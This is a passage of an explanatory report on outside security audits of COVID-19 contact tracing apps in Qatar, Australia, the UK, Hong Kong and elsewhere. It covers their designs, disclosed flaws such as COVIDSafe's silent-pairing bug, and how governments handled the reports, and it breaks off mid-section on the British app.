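# Public security audits of COVID-19 contact tracing apps and their lessons for outside scrutiny of AI

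## How contact tracing apps worked and how outsiders could examine them

A contact tracing app is a phone app that records or infers who was near whom, so that a health authority or the app itself can warn an infected person's contacts. Governments released such apps in a hurry during the COVID-19 pandemic. *On the Privacy and Integrity Risks of Contact-Tracing Applications* (Huang, Yegneswaran and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than 70 countries had launched one. Because the apps handled health data and records of who people met, outside security researchers examined many of them and published what they found. Those public audits are a useful precedent for a dispute over whether any researcher should be free to examine an artificial intelligence (AI) system already in wide use, or only selected researchers under conditions.

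Contact tracing is much older than the smartphone. In manual tracing, an official interviews an infected person, lists everyone that person was close to over the past two or three weeks, and calls them. As Ahmed, Michelin and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps*, people can't name the strangers they stood near in a supermarket queue, and the interviews need a large trained staff.

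Most of the apps detected nearby phones with Bluetooth, the short-range radio that links phones to headphones, though some used satellite location. Each phone broadcast a rotating identifier, a random-looking code that it replaced regularly so that nobody could follow the phone, and listened for the codes of other phones. The app estimated distance from the strength of the incoming signal. *A Critique of the Google Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN) Framework* (Hoepman, 2020) gives the usual threshold for a risky contact as one to two metres for 10 to 20 minutes. *Tracking, tracing, trust* (Leins, Culnane and Rubinstein, 2020) notes that distance estimates are often off by metres, depending on the make of phone, how it is held and whether it is in a bag.

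### One encounter in a centralised app

Google's *COVID-19 Exposure Notification Using Bluetooth Low Energy* describes two strangers, Alice and Bob, who have a long conversation sitting a few feet apart. A few days later, Bob tests positive. Their meeting illustrates both main designs equally well.

In a centralised app, the server receives or computes data on who met whom. The best-known protocol of this kind is BlueTrace, which Singapore's government wrote for its TraceTogether app. Australia built its COVIDSafe app on OpenTrace, the open-source implementation of BlueTrace.

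Users must first register. In the version that Ahmed and colleagues describe, each user gives a name, mobile number, age bracket and postcode, and the server checks the number by texting a one-time password. The server then sends each phone a temporary identifier, encrypted with a key that only the server holds. The recommended lifetime of an identifier in the BlueTrace protocol is 15 minutes.

When Alice and Bob sit down together, their phones swap messages containing each phone's current identifier, model and transmission power. Each phone adds the time and the received signal strength, then saves the record. At this point the server has no record of the meeting.

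If Bob tests positive and agrees to upload his log, a health official sets up the upload, the server issues another one-time password, and Bob's phone sends its whole list of encounters. The server decrypts each identifier, matches it to a phone number, and estimates how close the two phones were and for how long. It then draws up a list for the health officials, who contact Alice.

The server holds personal details of every user from registration, and Bob's upload adds a record of whom he was near, including people who never fall ill. Routine traffic may reveal more. Leins and colleagues point out that COVIDSafe phones fetched their identifiers one at a time instead of in a daily batch, so the authority could tell at least every two hours, and possibly every nine minutes, whether a given person's app was running.

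A centralised app does not need to collect users' names. Levy (2020) describes the design of one such app, the first British one, in *High level privacy and security design for NHS COVID-19 Contact Tracing App*. Levy was technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security agency. The server gave each installation a permanent random number, and the user supplied only the first part of a postcode. Once a day the phone re-encrypted this number so that only the server could read it, and broadcast the result. Users who felt ill could upload their log of broadcasts from nearby phones without waiting for a test. The server then recovered the installation numbers from the log and sent warnings through the app.

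The result was a graph of who had been near whom, with each person represented by a number. Levy judged that the graph held too little data to identify anyone, and thought the danger lay in the information officials might later add to it.

Levy also gave a security reason for keeping the matching in one place. An attacker could collect the codes of everyone around a hospital, report symptoms, and claim to have met them all. A central server, with people checking unusual bursts of warnings, has some chance of stopping that. Levy called the server in a decentralised system "essentially a dumb router" and thought such a system would have to wait for authenticated test results before warning anyone.

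### The same encounter in a decentralised app

In a decentralised app, each phone checks for itself whether it was near an infected user. The most influential design in Europe was DP-3T (Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing). A group of academics around Carmela Troncoso at the Swiss university EPFL published it in early April 2020. They still belonged to a consortium that favoured a centralised system, but later resigned from it. Also in April, Google and Apple announced a very similar design, Exposure Notification (GAEN), which they built into their phones' software.

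Neither Alice nor Bob registers. Each phone draws a new random key every day and computes its identifiers from that key and the clock. Leaving out some fixed labels, the formula in Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020) is:

identifier = AES(HKDF(daily key), interval number)

HKDF is a standard function that turns one key into another, and AES is a standard encryption method. The interval number counts ten-minute periods, 144 per day. In practice the phone switches to a new identifier about every 15 minutes, according to Google's *Exposure Notification Bluetooth Specification*. Anyone with the daily key can recompute all of that day's identifiers, but someone who has only overheard the identifiers cannot derive the key or tell that two of them came from the same phone.

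After the positive test, Bob needs proof that the result is real. *Privacy Guarantees of BLE Contact Tracing* (2021) describes, for example, how Virginia's health department gave each patient a six-digit PIN to type into its COVIDWISE app. If Bob consents, his phone then uploads its own daily keys for the last 14 days, but not the identifiers it received from other phones. The server adds Bob's keys to a public list.

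Alice's phone periodically downloads the list, recomputes the 144 identifiers for each key and checks whether it has received any of them within two hours of when they were due to be broadcast. If it finds a match, it calculates a risk score from the length of the contact and the signal strength. Alice sees a warning if the score exceeds the health authority's threshold.

Here the server receives only a set of random keys uploaded by someone with a positive test. It holds no record that Bob met Alice or that Alice received a warning. The health authority finds out about Alice only if she contacts it.

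Uploads still leak some information. Each arrives from an internet address, which can lead back to a person, and anyone watching the network can tell that a person who uploads has been diagnosed. Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, therefore advise the operator not to log addresses, and their design has every phone send dummy uploads from time to time. Their claim that users' privacy does not depend on the server's behavior is a little too strong, because an outsider cannot check whether the operator follows the advice about logs.

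Publishing the keys also creates a privacy risk, because someone who has placed Bluetooth receivers around a city can use Bob's keys to pick out his past identifiers and link them together. In the simplest version of DP-3T, each day's seed is a hash (a one-way scrambling) of the previous day's, SK<sub>t</sub> = H(SK<sub>t−1</sub>), so a single uploaded seed exposes every identifier from the first infectious day until the upload. GAEN's independent daily keys limit the linking to 24 hours at a time. Troncoso and colleagues recommended windows of two to four hours, which protect people better but require every phone to download more data.

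The literature uses the labels "centralised" and "decentralised" inconsistently. Huang and colleagues wrongly list the Singaporean, Australian and first British apps as decentralised, perhaps because the logs stayed on the phone until a user chose to upload them. Hoepman makes the opposite mistake by describing centralised systems as sending all contacts to a central database automatically, which BlueTrace did not do. A footnote in Hoepman's paper gives the test that works, which is to check where the matching takes place. A decentralised app is also not necessarily secure. *An Empirical Assessment of Global COVID-19 Contact Tracing Applications* (2020) gives the example of Hamagen, which was decentralised but relied on location data.

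### What an outsider could reach

An auditor can examine four parts of a contact tracing system: the app, the phone maker's software it runs on, the server, and the rules on data use.

The app was the easy part of the system to examine. Governments wanted everyone to install it, so they put it in the app stores, where anyone could download a copy to study. Troncoso and colleagues planned for this by including a "tech-savvy user" in their list of possible adversaries, a category that covers academics and campaign groups as well as hackers. Such a person can, without the government's cooperation, decompile the app (turn the released program back into something close to readable code), modify it, watch what it exchanges with the server, and set up antennas to record its Bluetooth signals.

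The phone maker's software matters most for apps built on GAEN. In those apps, Google's and Apple's code created the keys, broadcast and recorded the identifiers, and did the matching. The health authority's app checked the patient's authorisation, uploaded and downloaded keys, and showed the warning. Hoepman explains that Google and Apple had to approve an app before it could call their software. Ordinary apps could not read the recorded identifiers. An outsider with a phone could still record its radio signals, but researchers needed the companies' approval to test the software from their own app, and they needed access to the code to check it against the published specification. DP-3T (2020) urged both companies to allow an external audit for that check.

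Outsiders can see only how a server answers an ordinary app's requests, not its settings, logs or database. In many countries, researchers who try to break in without the operator's consent risk prosecution. Published server code helps, but it cannot prove that the operator runs it unchanged. Australia had not released COVIDSafe's server code when Leins and colleagues wrote, and they doubted whether, without it, users could know what they were consenting to.

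Anyone can read the laws and privacy policies that cover an app, but this is most useful when they compare them with what the app does. Leins and colleagues did this for COVIDSafe and noticed that neither its privacy policy nor its official privacy assessment mentioned that the app collected the make and model of nearby phones. Singapore's public guidance did disclose this collection for its own app, which was built from the same code. Outsiders cannot see, however, whether officials obey a rule about who may open the database.

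Matching contacts, the most sensitive step, mostly happened where outsiders could see least. Centralised apps did it on a government server and GAEN apps did it inside Google's and Apple's software, so the part that everyone could download often did the least.

### The vocabulary of security testing

Security researchers classify an auditor's access by how much of the system the auditor can see. With black-box access, the auditor can use the system and observe its outputs but cannot see inside it. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the internals, such as source code and server settings or, for an AI model, the learned numbers (model weights) that make it up. Reverse engineering means working out how a program behaves from the released program, without its source code. It takes time and skill, but it gives an outside auditor some of the information that white-box access would provide.

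A penetration test is a simulated attack that a system's owner authorises in advance, usually with agreed targets and dates. The testers report to the owner, who may or may not publish the report. A bug bounty pays outsiders for flaws they report under set rules. A public security test is an official invitation to anyone to test a system and report flaws. Switzerland held one for its SwissCovid app and published the reports and the replies to them.

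A researcher who finds a flaw has to decide when to make it public. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports it privately to the maker and publishes after the maker fixes it or a deadline passes. The flaw may then receive a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives everyone the same name for it. The maker may also choose risk acceptance, which means acknowledging the flaw but leaving it unfixed. Makers that agree to fix a flaw can still be slow. When two researchers found flaws in the first British app, Levy thanked them and promised to address the problems, but warned that this might take several releases, according to the BBC's *Coronavirus*.

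### Why so many audits appeared at once

Haste was one cause. Australia's government announced COVIDSafe on 14 April 2020 and released it on 26 April. Levy labelled the paper on the British design version 0.1 and warned that details might change before release. Official checks sometimes lagged behind development. In the United States, 26 states built GAEN apps, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, recommended that health authorities commission an independent assessment and publish it. A congressional watchdog found that most states with an app had not commissioned one, and *A Security & Privacy Analysis of US-based Contact Tracing Apps* (2022) cites that gap as a reason for its outside analysis.

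The apps also came from governments, and many people did not trust theirs. *Trust, COVIDSafe, and the Role of Government* (Compton, 2020) cites a figure of 43 per cent for trust in national government among citizens of OECD countries. It also quotes an Australian who, when told that people happily install Facebook, replied that Mark Zuckerberg "can't lock you up". Some fears had a basis. Huang and colleagues report that users of Bahrain's BeAware app became unwitting contestants in a television game show, whose host rang citizens at random and rewarded them for following distancing rules.

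Some countries made their apps compulsory, which made flaws harder to dismiss because users could not protect themselves by deleting the app. Qatar's app carried penalties of up to three years in prison and a fine of 200,000 riyals (about $55,000) for people who did not use it, and Huang and colleagues describe India's Aarogya Setu as mandatory for moving around the country. Australia's app was voluntary, but the prime minister suggested that any early easing of restrictions would depend on how many people installed it.

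Governments that relied on persuasion had a reason to invite scrutiny. The UK's NHS (2020) promised on 24 April to be "totally open and transparent" about the choices users had in its app, and Levy wrote of an intention to publish the code. Because some apps shared code, auditors could find a weakness in one that also affected others. A weakness in OpenTrace could affect the apps in both Singapore and Australia, and one in GAEN could affect dozens of apps.

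The main reason outsiders could examine the apps was probably that they were free to download. A researcher with a laptop and a couple of phones could start the same day, but how far they could get depended on the kind of audit.

| Kind of audit | What the auditor had | Whose cooperation it needed | What usually stayed out of view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audit without the government's help | The released app, its network traffic and its Bluetooth signals | Nobody's | Server code, settings and logs |
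| Review of published source code | Code for the app, and sometimes for the server | The government's, to publish the code | Whether the running system matched the code |
| Test that a government organised | Whatever the organiser opened to testers | The government's, to set the scope and rules | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Test of Google's and Apple's software | Phones running it, the specifications and the radio signals | Nobody's for observation; the companies' for calling the software from an app | Much of the code inside the phone |
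| Automated survey of many apps | Dozens of released apps and a scanning program | Nobody's | The servers, and flaws that the scanner does not look for |

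## Audits made without the government's help

Some auditors used only the released app and the data it exchanged with its server, which every user had. They found a flaw in Qatar's app that exposed more than a million people's personal data, and several flaws in Australia's app within hours of its release.

### Qatar's EHTERAZ

Qatar's interior ministry developed EHTERAZ, which used satellite location and Bluetooth. The app gave each user a QR code whose colour showed their health status: green for healthy, grey for suspected, yellow for in quarantine and red for a confirmed infection. It became compulsory on 22 May 2020.

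The day before, Amnesty International's Security Lab discovered that strangers could fetch other people's codes. To display a code, the app sent the user's national ID number to a central server, which returned a code containing personal details. These included the user's name in English and Arabic, their health status, the GPS coordinates of the place where a quarantined user had to stay, and the name of the medical facility treating a user for COVID-19.

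The server did not authenticate these requests, meaning it did not check whether a request came from the person whose ID number it contained. Servers normally require a password, or a secret issued to the app when the user registered. EHTERAZ's server required only the ID number, so anyone who knew a person's number could look up that person's details.

On its own, this flaw would have exposed people one at a time, but the format of the ID numbers made it much worse. Qatari national IDs follow a consistent pattern, so an attacker's program could generate every possible number, send each one to the server and save the responses. More than a million people had downloaded the app from Google's store alone, and such a program could have exposed all of them. A login secret would have prevented this, and using long random identifiers instead of national IDs would at least have made guessing impractical.

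Amnesty alerted the Qatari authorities on 21 May, shortly after the discovery. By the end of 22 May, the authorities had removed the names and locations from the server's replies, and on 24 May they released an update that appeared to add authentication. Amnesty praised the speed of the response but said it could not verify whether the changes met sufficient security standards.

The fault was on the server, but Amnesty could find it because it showed up in the replies to ordinary requests. Proving it, however, meant fetching personal data from a government computer, which is legally riskier than studying an app on one's own phone.

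### COVIDSafe on launch night

Australia's government released COVIDSafe on the evening of 26 April 2020 without publishing its source code. Huntley (2021), in *COVIDSafe*, describes decompiling the Android version that night and posting the result on the code-sharing site GitHub "without consideration of legalities". Huntley, a software engineer, then helped organise a group of volunteers that included the Bluetooth product developer Jim Mussared, the mobile app developer Richard Nelson and the cryptographer Vanessa Teague. Huntley took part in the dispute that followed and writes with open anger at the government, so the important claims in that account need support from other sources.

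Teague, Chris Culnane, Eleanor McMurtry and Robert Merkel published the first detailed analysis the next day. They objected that COVIDSafe changed its identifiers only every two hours, while Singapore's TraceTogether changed them every 15 minutes. The Register's *Australian contact-tracing app leaks telling info and increases chances of third-party tracking* (2020) gives their example of a cheap Bluetooth gadget that records a person's identifier at home. If the person then goes to a shopping centre, any device there that cooperates with the gadget can recognise the same identifier. With a 15-minute limit, the identifier would often have changed on the way. Ahmed and colleagues point out a practical advantage of the longer lifetime, which is that phones had to download new identifiers less often.

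The four also found that the app stored in plain text the model of every phone it encountered. A phone model rarely identifies a stranger, but someone with control over a partner's phone could check the log for the model used by an acquaintance they suspected the partner of meeting. *An Empirical Assessment of Global COVID-19 Contact Tracing Applications* confirms that version 1.0.11 kept its whole contact history unencrypted, and that a later version encrypted it.

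A third complaint was about consent. Infected users could not remove any records before uploading the log, so someone who wanted to warn strangers on a train also had to give the government a detailed record of time spent with family and friends, unless they had remembered to switch the app off.

According to the analysis, the app did not appear to be an immediate danger to users and posed serious privacy problems mainly for people who regarded the central authority as an adversary.

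### One bug in two countries

The volunteers soon found that some identifiers did not expire at all, a worse problem than a long lifetime. When two phones with COVIDSafe met, one read the other's current identifier and then sent its own details in return. The Android app saved a copy of the identifier it had given out under the Bluetooth address of the device that had read it. It deleted the copy only when that device completed the exchange, even if the two-hour expiry had passed.

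A device that kept the same address, read the identifier and never replied would therefore receive the same identifier at every later encounter until the app restarted. The public catalogue of flaws lists this bug as CVE-2020-12857, and INCIBE's *CVE-2020-12857* (2020), an entry in a Spanish copy of the catalogue, rates its severity 7.5 out of 10.

Gray and Winterford, in *Australia's COVID-19 app is buggy, not yet operational*, explain how an attacker could use flaws in the app to track someone. The attacker needed to place a phone or similar device within 10 to 20 metres of the target once, for instance near their workplace. After that, cheap devices in other places could recognise the target's phone. The attack did not work over the internet. Gray and Winterford still recommended installing the app.

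COVIDSafe had inherited the bug from Singapore's OpenTrace code, so both governments received reports of it. According to Huntley, the first Australian report went to the health department's privacy mailbox at 1:19 a.m. on 27 April. Others followed that day through the app's feedback form and to a defence department address. The Singaporean team received its report at 12:38 a.m. on 30 April and had corrected the public code by 7:11 p.m. that day. Australia's fix arrived on 14 May, 17 days after the first report.

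Other sources support these dates. Gray and Winterford reported at the time that the Australian government had received details of the flaws within seven hours of the app's release and had not responded. In early May, The Register's *Australian contact-tracing app sent no data to contact-tracers* reported Huntley's statement that Singapore had fixed the bug on the same day and Australia had not. Mussared told Gizmodo Australia (2020) that version 1.0.17, the update of 14 May, fixed it, and the catalogue lists only earlier versions as vulnerable. Most of this information comes from the same small group of volunteers, but they gave it while events were under way, when the government could have contradicted it.

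Huntley is a little unfair in calling the 5 May update "visual changes only". The Australian Department of Health's *Report on the operation and effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2021) also summarises it as interface improvements and a rebrand. But Bushell-Embling (2020), in *DTA publishes COVIDSafe source code*, adds that the update stopped notifications from sending some iPhone users back to the registration screen and fixed a problem on some Android phones. Huntley was right that it did not fix the privacy flaws.

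Singapore's 18 and a half hours are not directly comparable with Australia's 17 days, because Singapore's period ended with a change to public source code and Australia's with an update in the app stores. Singaporean users may have waited longer than a day for the corrected app. Singapore's developers also had the advantage of having written the code.

Even so, a correction was publicly available from 30 April, and Australia took another two weeks to release one. The delay probably had more to do with how the government handled reports than with any technical difficulty. The government was not always slow, however. Nelson found that an attacker could disable COVIDSafe on every iPhone nearby, and wrote that the responsible agency quickly acknowledged the problem and provided a fix. The update of 14 May also included that fix.

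### The silent-pairing flaw

The most serious flaw the volunteers found affected apps in several countries. It involved pairing, which sets up two Bluetooth devices, such as a phone and headphones, to recognise each other in future.

Every phone has a permanent Bluetooth address, which modern phones hide by broadcasting temporary addresses instead. When two devices pair, they exchange their permanent addresses and a key that lets each recognise the other whichever temporary address it is using. This is safe as long as the user chooses which devices to pair with.

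Mussared and Tiu, a researcher at the Australian National University, showed in *COVIDSafe-CVE-2020-12856* (2020) that a nearby attacker could pair with an Android phone running COVIDSafe without the owner noticing. The app connected to any device that presented itself as another COVIDSafe phone, and the attacker could turn that connection into a pairing. This gave the attacker the phone's permanent address and a permanent key, either of which could be used to track the phone for a long time. Rotating identifiers did not prevent this. Deleting the app did not help either, because the address and key belonged to the phone.

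The weakness was in the way OpenTrace used Bluetooth, so it also affected apps in other countries. The flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), *CVE-2020-12856*, also lists Singapore's TraceTogether and ABTraceTogether from Alberta, Canada. Huntley adds Morocco and Poland. The flaw received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

Huntley describes more serious attacks than the other sources do. After pairing, Huntley writes, the attacker's device could pose as a keyboard, network adapter or audio device, and so control the phone or listen through its microphone. Huntley says this exposed six million Australians. Mussared and Tiu mention only tracking in their public summary. However, *The COVIDSafe App* (Mussared and McMurtry, 2020) refers to further attacks whose details were not yet public, so some of the extra effects are plausible. The figure of six million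 is probably too high, because it counts everyone who had registered, including iPhone users, and Mussared and Tiu identified the problem in COVIDSafe's Android version.

They reported the flaw on 5 May to the Digital Transformation Agency, the government body responsible for the app. On 18 May they sent a draft paper to the developers of other apps, and a brief entry appeared in the public catalogue. They published the full paper on 19 June.

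The fix came out on 26 May, three weeks after the report. Mussared and Tiu name version 1.0.18 as the first safe one. Version 1.0.17 had appeared on 14 May, and the health department's release history lists a "malicious beacon fix" in the next update, on 26 May. The agency released that update gradually, so some users will have received it later.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Strengthening privacy protections for COVIDSafe app users* (2020) mentions better privacy, an extra layer of encryption and the removal of device names, and thanks the researchers who had helped. Users deciding whether to install the update could not have learned from this announcement that it fixed a critical flaw, which had let strangers pair with their phones.

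Mussared and Tiu coordinated the disclosure of the flaw without an outside coordinator. They kept the details private for 45 days, including 24 days after the Australian fix. They had to find the right people in several governments, and Huntley recalls that they resorted to messaging foreign officials on LinkedIn.

Part of the problem the volunteers found while examining the government app was in Android itself. OSV's *ASB-A-157038281* (2020), a record in a database of flaws in open-source software, lists a silent-pairing fault in Android's Bluetooth code under the same catalogue number, with a fix in the November 2020 security update.

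The May fix also left open another way to obtain a phone's permanent address. GCVE (2020) published a further entry in September, covering versions of COVIDSafe up to 1.0.21. An attacker could trick those versions into connecting over an older form of Bluetooth that revealed the address.

### Where the reports went

The volunteers' findings got very different treatment depending on the flaw and on who received the report.

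| Flaw | Reported or published in 2020 | Fixed | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cached identifier, Singapore | 30 April | 30 April, in the public code | Under 19 hours |
| Cached identifier, Australia | 27 April | 14 May, in the released app | 17 days |
| Silent pairing, Australia | 5 May | 26 May, in the released app | 21 days |
| Two-hour identifiers, Australia | 27 April | By 7 September | Up to 19 weeks |

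The last row describes a design choice rather than a bug, which may be why it took longest to change. In September, the Digital Transformation Agency announced in *Key COVIDSafe improvements enhance and protect your privacy* (2020) that the data phones exchanged now changed every seven and a half minutes. That is half the interval used in Singapore, which the critics had taken as their standard.

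In the first weeks, Australia had no formal process for reporting security flaws. Huntley told The Register that emails to public government addresses had gone unanswered for a week, and that officials could be reached only through personal contacts. Huntley later credited a radio broadcast, after which the agency called. Both accounts may be true, and neither describes a report that succeeded through an official channel.

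When Gizmodo Australia asked about a disclosure programme, the agency pointed to the app's "Report an Issue" function and a support email address. iTnews' *DTA swamped with COVIDSafe app feedback in first month* reports more than 20,000 emails and thousands of phone calls in that month. Staff had to find reports of tracking flaws among messages from people who could not register. Officials also told a parliamentary committee that they had "limited" capacity to engage with developers and were working through a backlog.

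The legal terms were also one-sided. People who wanted to read the official source code had to agree to report any vulnerability promptly, but Gizmodo Australia noted that the draft privacy law did not protect researchers who tested the app's security.

Communication improved from August 2020, when the agency began accepting comments directly in its code repository. In November it published a new version of the Bluetooth code there for comment, about three weeks before releasing it to users, but four days after the release it had to patch a problem that outsiders had spotted. In 2021 Huntley was still asking the government for a vulnerability disclosure policy.

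Bushell-Embling reports that security agencies, academics and industry specialists reviewed the app's source code before the government launched it. Sibenco, an Australian legal advisory firm, names the Cyber Security Cooperative Research Centre and Data61, the digital research arm of the national science agency, as reviewers. The reviewers had access to code that the volunteers lacked, but the volunteers reported the tracking flaws within seven hours of the release. So either the reviewers had missed the flaws or the government had released the app anyway.

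The launch came only 12 days after the announcement, which may explain some of this. Selby (2021), in *The Efficacy, Equity and Externalities of Australia's COVIDSafe App*, argues that contact tracing apps are fragile combinations of software and physical equipment and need more analysis before deployment. The caching bug fits that description. It appeared only when another device behaved unlike an ordinary phone, so a reviewer who checked the normal exchange between two phones could easily have missed it.

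The agency published the app's source code on 8 May, 12 days after the launch. It kept the server code private, saying this protected users' privacy and the system's integrity. Teague objected that all the important encryption happened on the server. On 25 May Mussared and McMurtry included the missing server code in a list of seven unresolved issues, arguing that without it nobody could check whether the encryption complied with the privacy policy. They also listed reports that COVIDSafe interfered with other Bluetooth apps, including glucose monitors for people with diabetes, causing missed alarms.

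The volunteers found the caching bug and the silent-pairing flaw by decompiling the app, before its code was published. Faults on iPhones took longer to diagnose. On 27 April, Teague and colleagues described a problem with how identifiers were replaced on iPhones, but other volunteers worked out the cause only on 21 May, nearly two weeks after the code release. The published code may have helped them, but Teague and colleagues had noticed the symptom without it.

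People found some faults simply by watching the app run. In June, Nelson studied its debugging logs and found that an iPhone could become unable to fetch new identifiers while it was locked. iTnews' *COVIDSafe app encounter logging bug uncovered on iOS* gives Nelson's example of Alice, who puts her phone in her bag and goes to a football match. Her phone records the people around her, but theirs do not record her, so nobody will warn her if one of them tests positive. If all the phones are in this state, they record no encounters at all. This fault mattered at least as much as the privacy flaws, because the app's only purpose was to record encounters.

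### Tracking that was part of the design

The flaws in EHTERAZ and COVIDSafe were mostly mistakes, and their makers could fix them without changing the apps' purpose. Amnesty's Security Lab also examined apps whose worst features were intentional. For its June 2020 survey, it analyzed 11 apps in detail, three from Europe (France, Iceland and Norway) and eight from the Middle East and North Africa (Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Israel, Lebanon, Tunisia and Algeria).

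Amnesty International's *Bahrain, Kuwait and Norway's contact-tracing apps among most privacy-infringing* singles out Bahrain's BeAware, Kuwait's Shlonik and Norway's Smittestopp for live or nearly live tracking of users. All three apps frequently uploaded GPS coordinates to a central server. The authorities could easily link those coordinates to a name, because Bahrain and Kuwait required a national ID number at registration and Norway required a phone number.

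The apps in Bahrain and Kuwait could also connect to a Bluetooth bracelet used to enforce quarantine, so the authorities would know if the wearer left the phone behind. The Kuwaiti app regularly checked the distance between the bracelet and the phone and uploaded location data every ten minutes. In Bahrain, everyone registered for home quarantine had to wear the bracelet or face legal penalties.

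EHTERAZ could also switch on live location tracking for all users or for chosen individuals, although the feature was off when Amnesty examined the app. An auditor who only watched the app's network traffic would have missed it, because a phone sends no location data while tracking is off. Finding an inactive feature like this generally requires reading the app's code.

Amnesty shared its findings with Norway's government and data protection agency, and Norway suspended its app the day before the survey appeared. Amnesty urged Bahrain and Kuwait to suspend theirs too. A technical audit is less decisive in such cases than it was for EHTERAZ's server, which let strangers download patients' details. Nobody in Qatar's government defended that flaw, but a government that wants to know where people are may not regard an accurate description of its app as criticism.

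Privacy International's *Vietnamese contact tracing app broadcasts fixed ID* reports that reverse engineering of Bluezone, Vietnam's official app, revealed that each installation broadcast a six-character code that never changed. Anyone with a Bluetooth receiver could use the code to track a user from place to place, although the app was supposed to keep its users anonymous. The codes were also predictable, so an attacker could imitate other users.

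### Findings that officials rejected

Governments did not always accept what the auditors found. In June 2020 the French security researcher Baptiste Robert criticised Pakistan's COVID-19 Gov PK app, which about 500,000 people had downloaded. The app showed users a map of infected people nearby. According to Dawn's *Govt's Covid-19 app sparks furore over security flaws* (2020), Robert found that the app downloaded those people's exact coordinates, contained a password in its code, and sent some requests to the server without encryption.

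The head of Pakistan's National IT Board replied that the app showed a circle rather than exact coordinates, with a radius of 10 metres for people who had declared their own infection and 300 metres for a quarantine site. The board's head added that the password was only a keyword that limited server access to mobile apps, and that all connections were encrypted.

The first point does not really answer Robert, who was describing the data that reached the phone, not what appeared on the screen. An app can download an exact position and then draw a circle around it, and a circle of 10 metres often covers a single house. On the password, a Pakistani technology executive told Dawn that every copy of the Android app contained the username and password, where anyone could read them. A separate test on the security website ImmuniWeb also found potentially sensitive data written into the code. The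 encryption claim is harder to settle from the published statements, but a strength of this method is that anyone with a copy of that version could have tested the claim without relying on either side's word.

Hong Kong's LeaveHomeSafe app led to a longer argument. Users scanned QR codes in shops, public buildings and taxis, and the app warned them if an infected person had been to the same place. From November 2021, anyone entering a government-run building had to use it. Many people distrusted the app, and some carried a second phone to keep it away from their private data.

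The Polish security firm 7ASecurity audited the Android and iPhone versions of Hong Kong's COVID tracking app in April and May 2022 for the Hong Kong Democracy Council. Radio Free Asia's *Independent audit of Hong Kong COVID tracking system discloses vulnerabilities* (2022) reports eight vulnerabilities and four lesser weaknesses. The auditors rated three of the 12 findings high or critical.

The audit found that the Android app did not properly check certificates, the digital documents that prove a server's identity. An attacker between the phone and the server could have read their communications without triggering a warning. The Android app could also save images of vaccination and test records to a removable memory card, which a thief could read on a computer. The iPhone version stored most of its files with the weakest data protection available on the phone.

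The auditors could not prove any deliberate tracking or clear privacy violation in the app, and thought many of the problems probably came from mistakes or third-party code. They could not use the whole app because they lacked Hong Kong health code credentials and valid vaccination or test codes, and they warned that the parts they could not reach might contain more vulnerabilities.

Hong Kong's government dismissed the findings as "inaccurate reports and unfair allegations" and said that the apps had never had a security or privacy incident. Even if that was true, the apps could still have been insecure, since a flaw can exist before anyone exploits it. The government's website also cited a December 2021 audit that had found one low-priority issue. 7ASecurity took the contrast with its own findings as a strong sign that no competent firm had examined the apps before. That is possible, but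 the earlier auditors may also have had a narrower assignment or a different version of the app.

The audit's backers had plain political interests. A campaign group commissioned the audit, and the Open Technology Fund paid for it. The fund and Radio Free Asia both belonged to the United States Agency for Global Media, an arm of the US government. These interests are a good reason to be cautious about 7ASecurity's view of the earlier audit, because that view rests on judgment. They matter less for the certificate flaw, which any other security firm could look for in the same version of the app.

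### What the released app could not show

After Qatar updated its app, Amnesty saw what seemed to be a new layer of authentication. To be sure the fix was sound, Amnesty would have needed to know how the server checked each request and whether every other route to the same data had the same protection. It could not have learned this from seeing a few requests refused.

In September 2020 the agency published a specification of COVIDSafe's cryptography, which explained how the server was supposed to create and decrypt identifiers. Without the server code, the volunteers could check only the parts of the specification that covered the phone app.

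The volunteers also could not see how officials used the data, because examining this required legal authority. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the country's privacy regulator, had that authority, and its *COVIDSafe Assessment 3* covered the central data store and the health officials' portal as well as the app. The volunteers could not learn from the app how useful its data was to contact tracers. *COVID Down Under* (2022) recounts that the tracers got little from it in the end.

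Finally, the released app contained no record of earlier attacks. Amnesty could show that anyone had been able to collect the details of EHTERAZ's users before 22 May, but it could not find out whether anyone had done so. Any evidence of that would have been in the server's logs, which belonged to the interior ministry.

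## Reviews of published source code

Some governments published the source code of their apps, and Germany also published its server code. Source code is the program as its developers wrote it, with descriptive names and explanatory comments, so reviewing it takes much less work than decompiling a released app. Outsiders reported flaws in the British, German, Spanish, Irish and Canadian apps, but several of these were visible without the code. The reports therefore only partly support the argument, made by supporters of open code, that it is safer because anyone can look for flaws.

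### Seven problems in the British beta

The health secretary promised on 12 April 2020 to publish the code of the first British app, according to a timeline by the research centre PETRAS (2020). Levy's design paper, published on 3 May, began with the words "Code is truth", a warning that the program might differ from the description. On 7 May NHSX, the digital innovation unit of the National Health Service, published the code of the Android and iPhone apps while it was testing a beta version on the Isle of Wight.

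NHSX withheld the server code. In *The code behind the NHS Covid-19 App*, Eden promised that it would follow "shortly" and explained that the published files left out the keys needed to connect to the server. Outsiders could read the code and build the app, but their copy could not send or receive contact tracing data. In Digital Health News' *Google Analytics trackers in contact-tracing app code ‘risks re-identification’* (2020), the open source advocate Rob Dyke complained that NHSX had "dumped" 950 files at once instead of developing the app in public. Even so, more than 700 people were following the code by 11 May, and eight developers had contributed fixes.

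Chris Culnane and Vanessa Teague, who had already examined Australia's COVIDSafe, read the Android code alongside the design papers. On 12 May, five days after the code came out, they sent the NCSC an early version of their report, which described seven problems.

One weakness was in registration. When a user registered, the server sent the phone an installation number, a shared secret key, and the server's public key. The phone used the public key to encrypt its broadcast code and the secret key to prove that its records were genuine. The server sent all of this over TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections, which protects data only until it reaches the machine at the other end. Anyone who controlled that machine could copy the secret key and forge contacts in the user's name. They could also replace the public key with their own. The phone would then encrypt its broadcasts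 for the attacker, the NHS server could not read them, and the user would never receive a warning.

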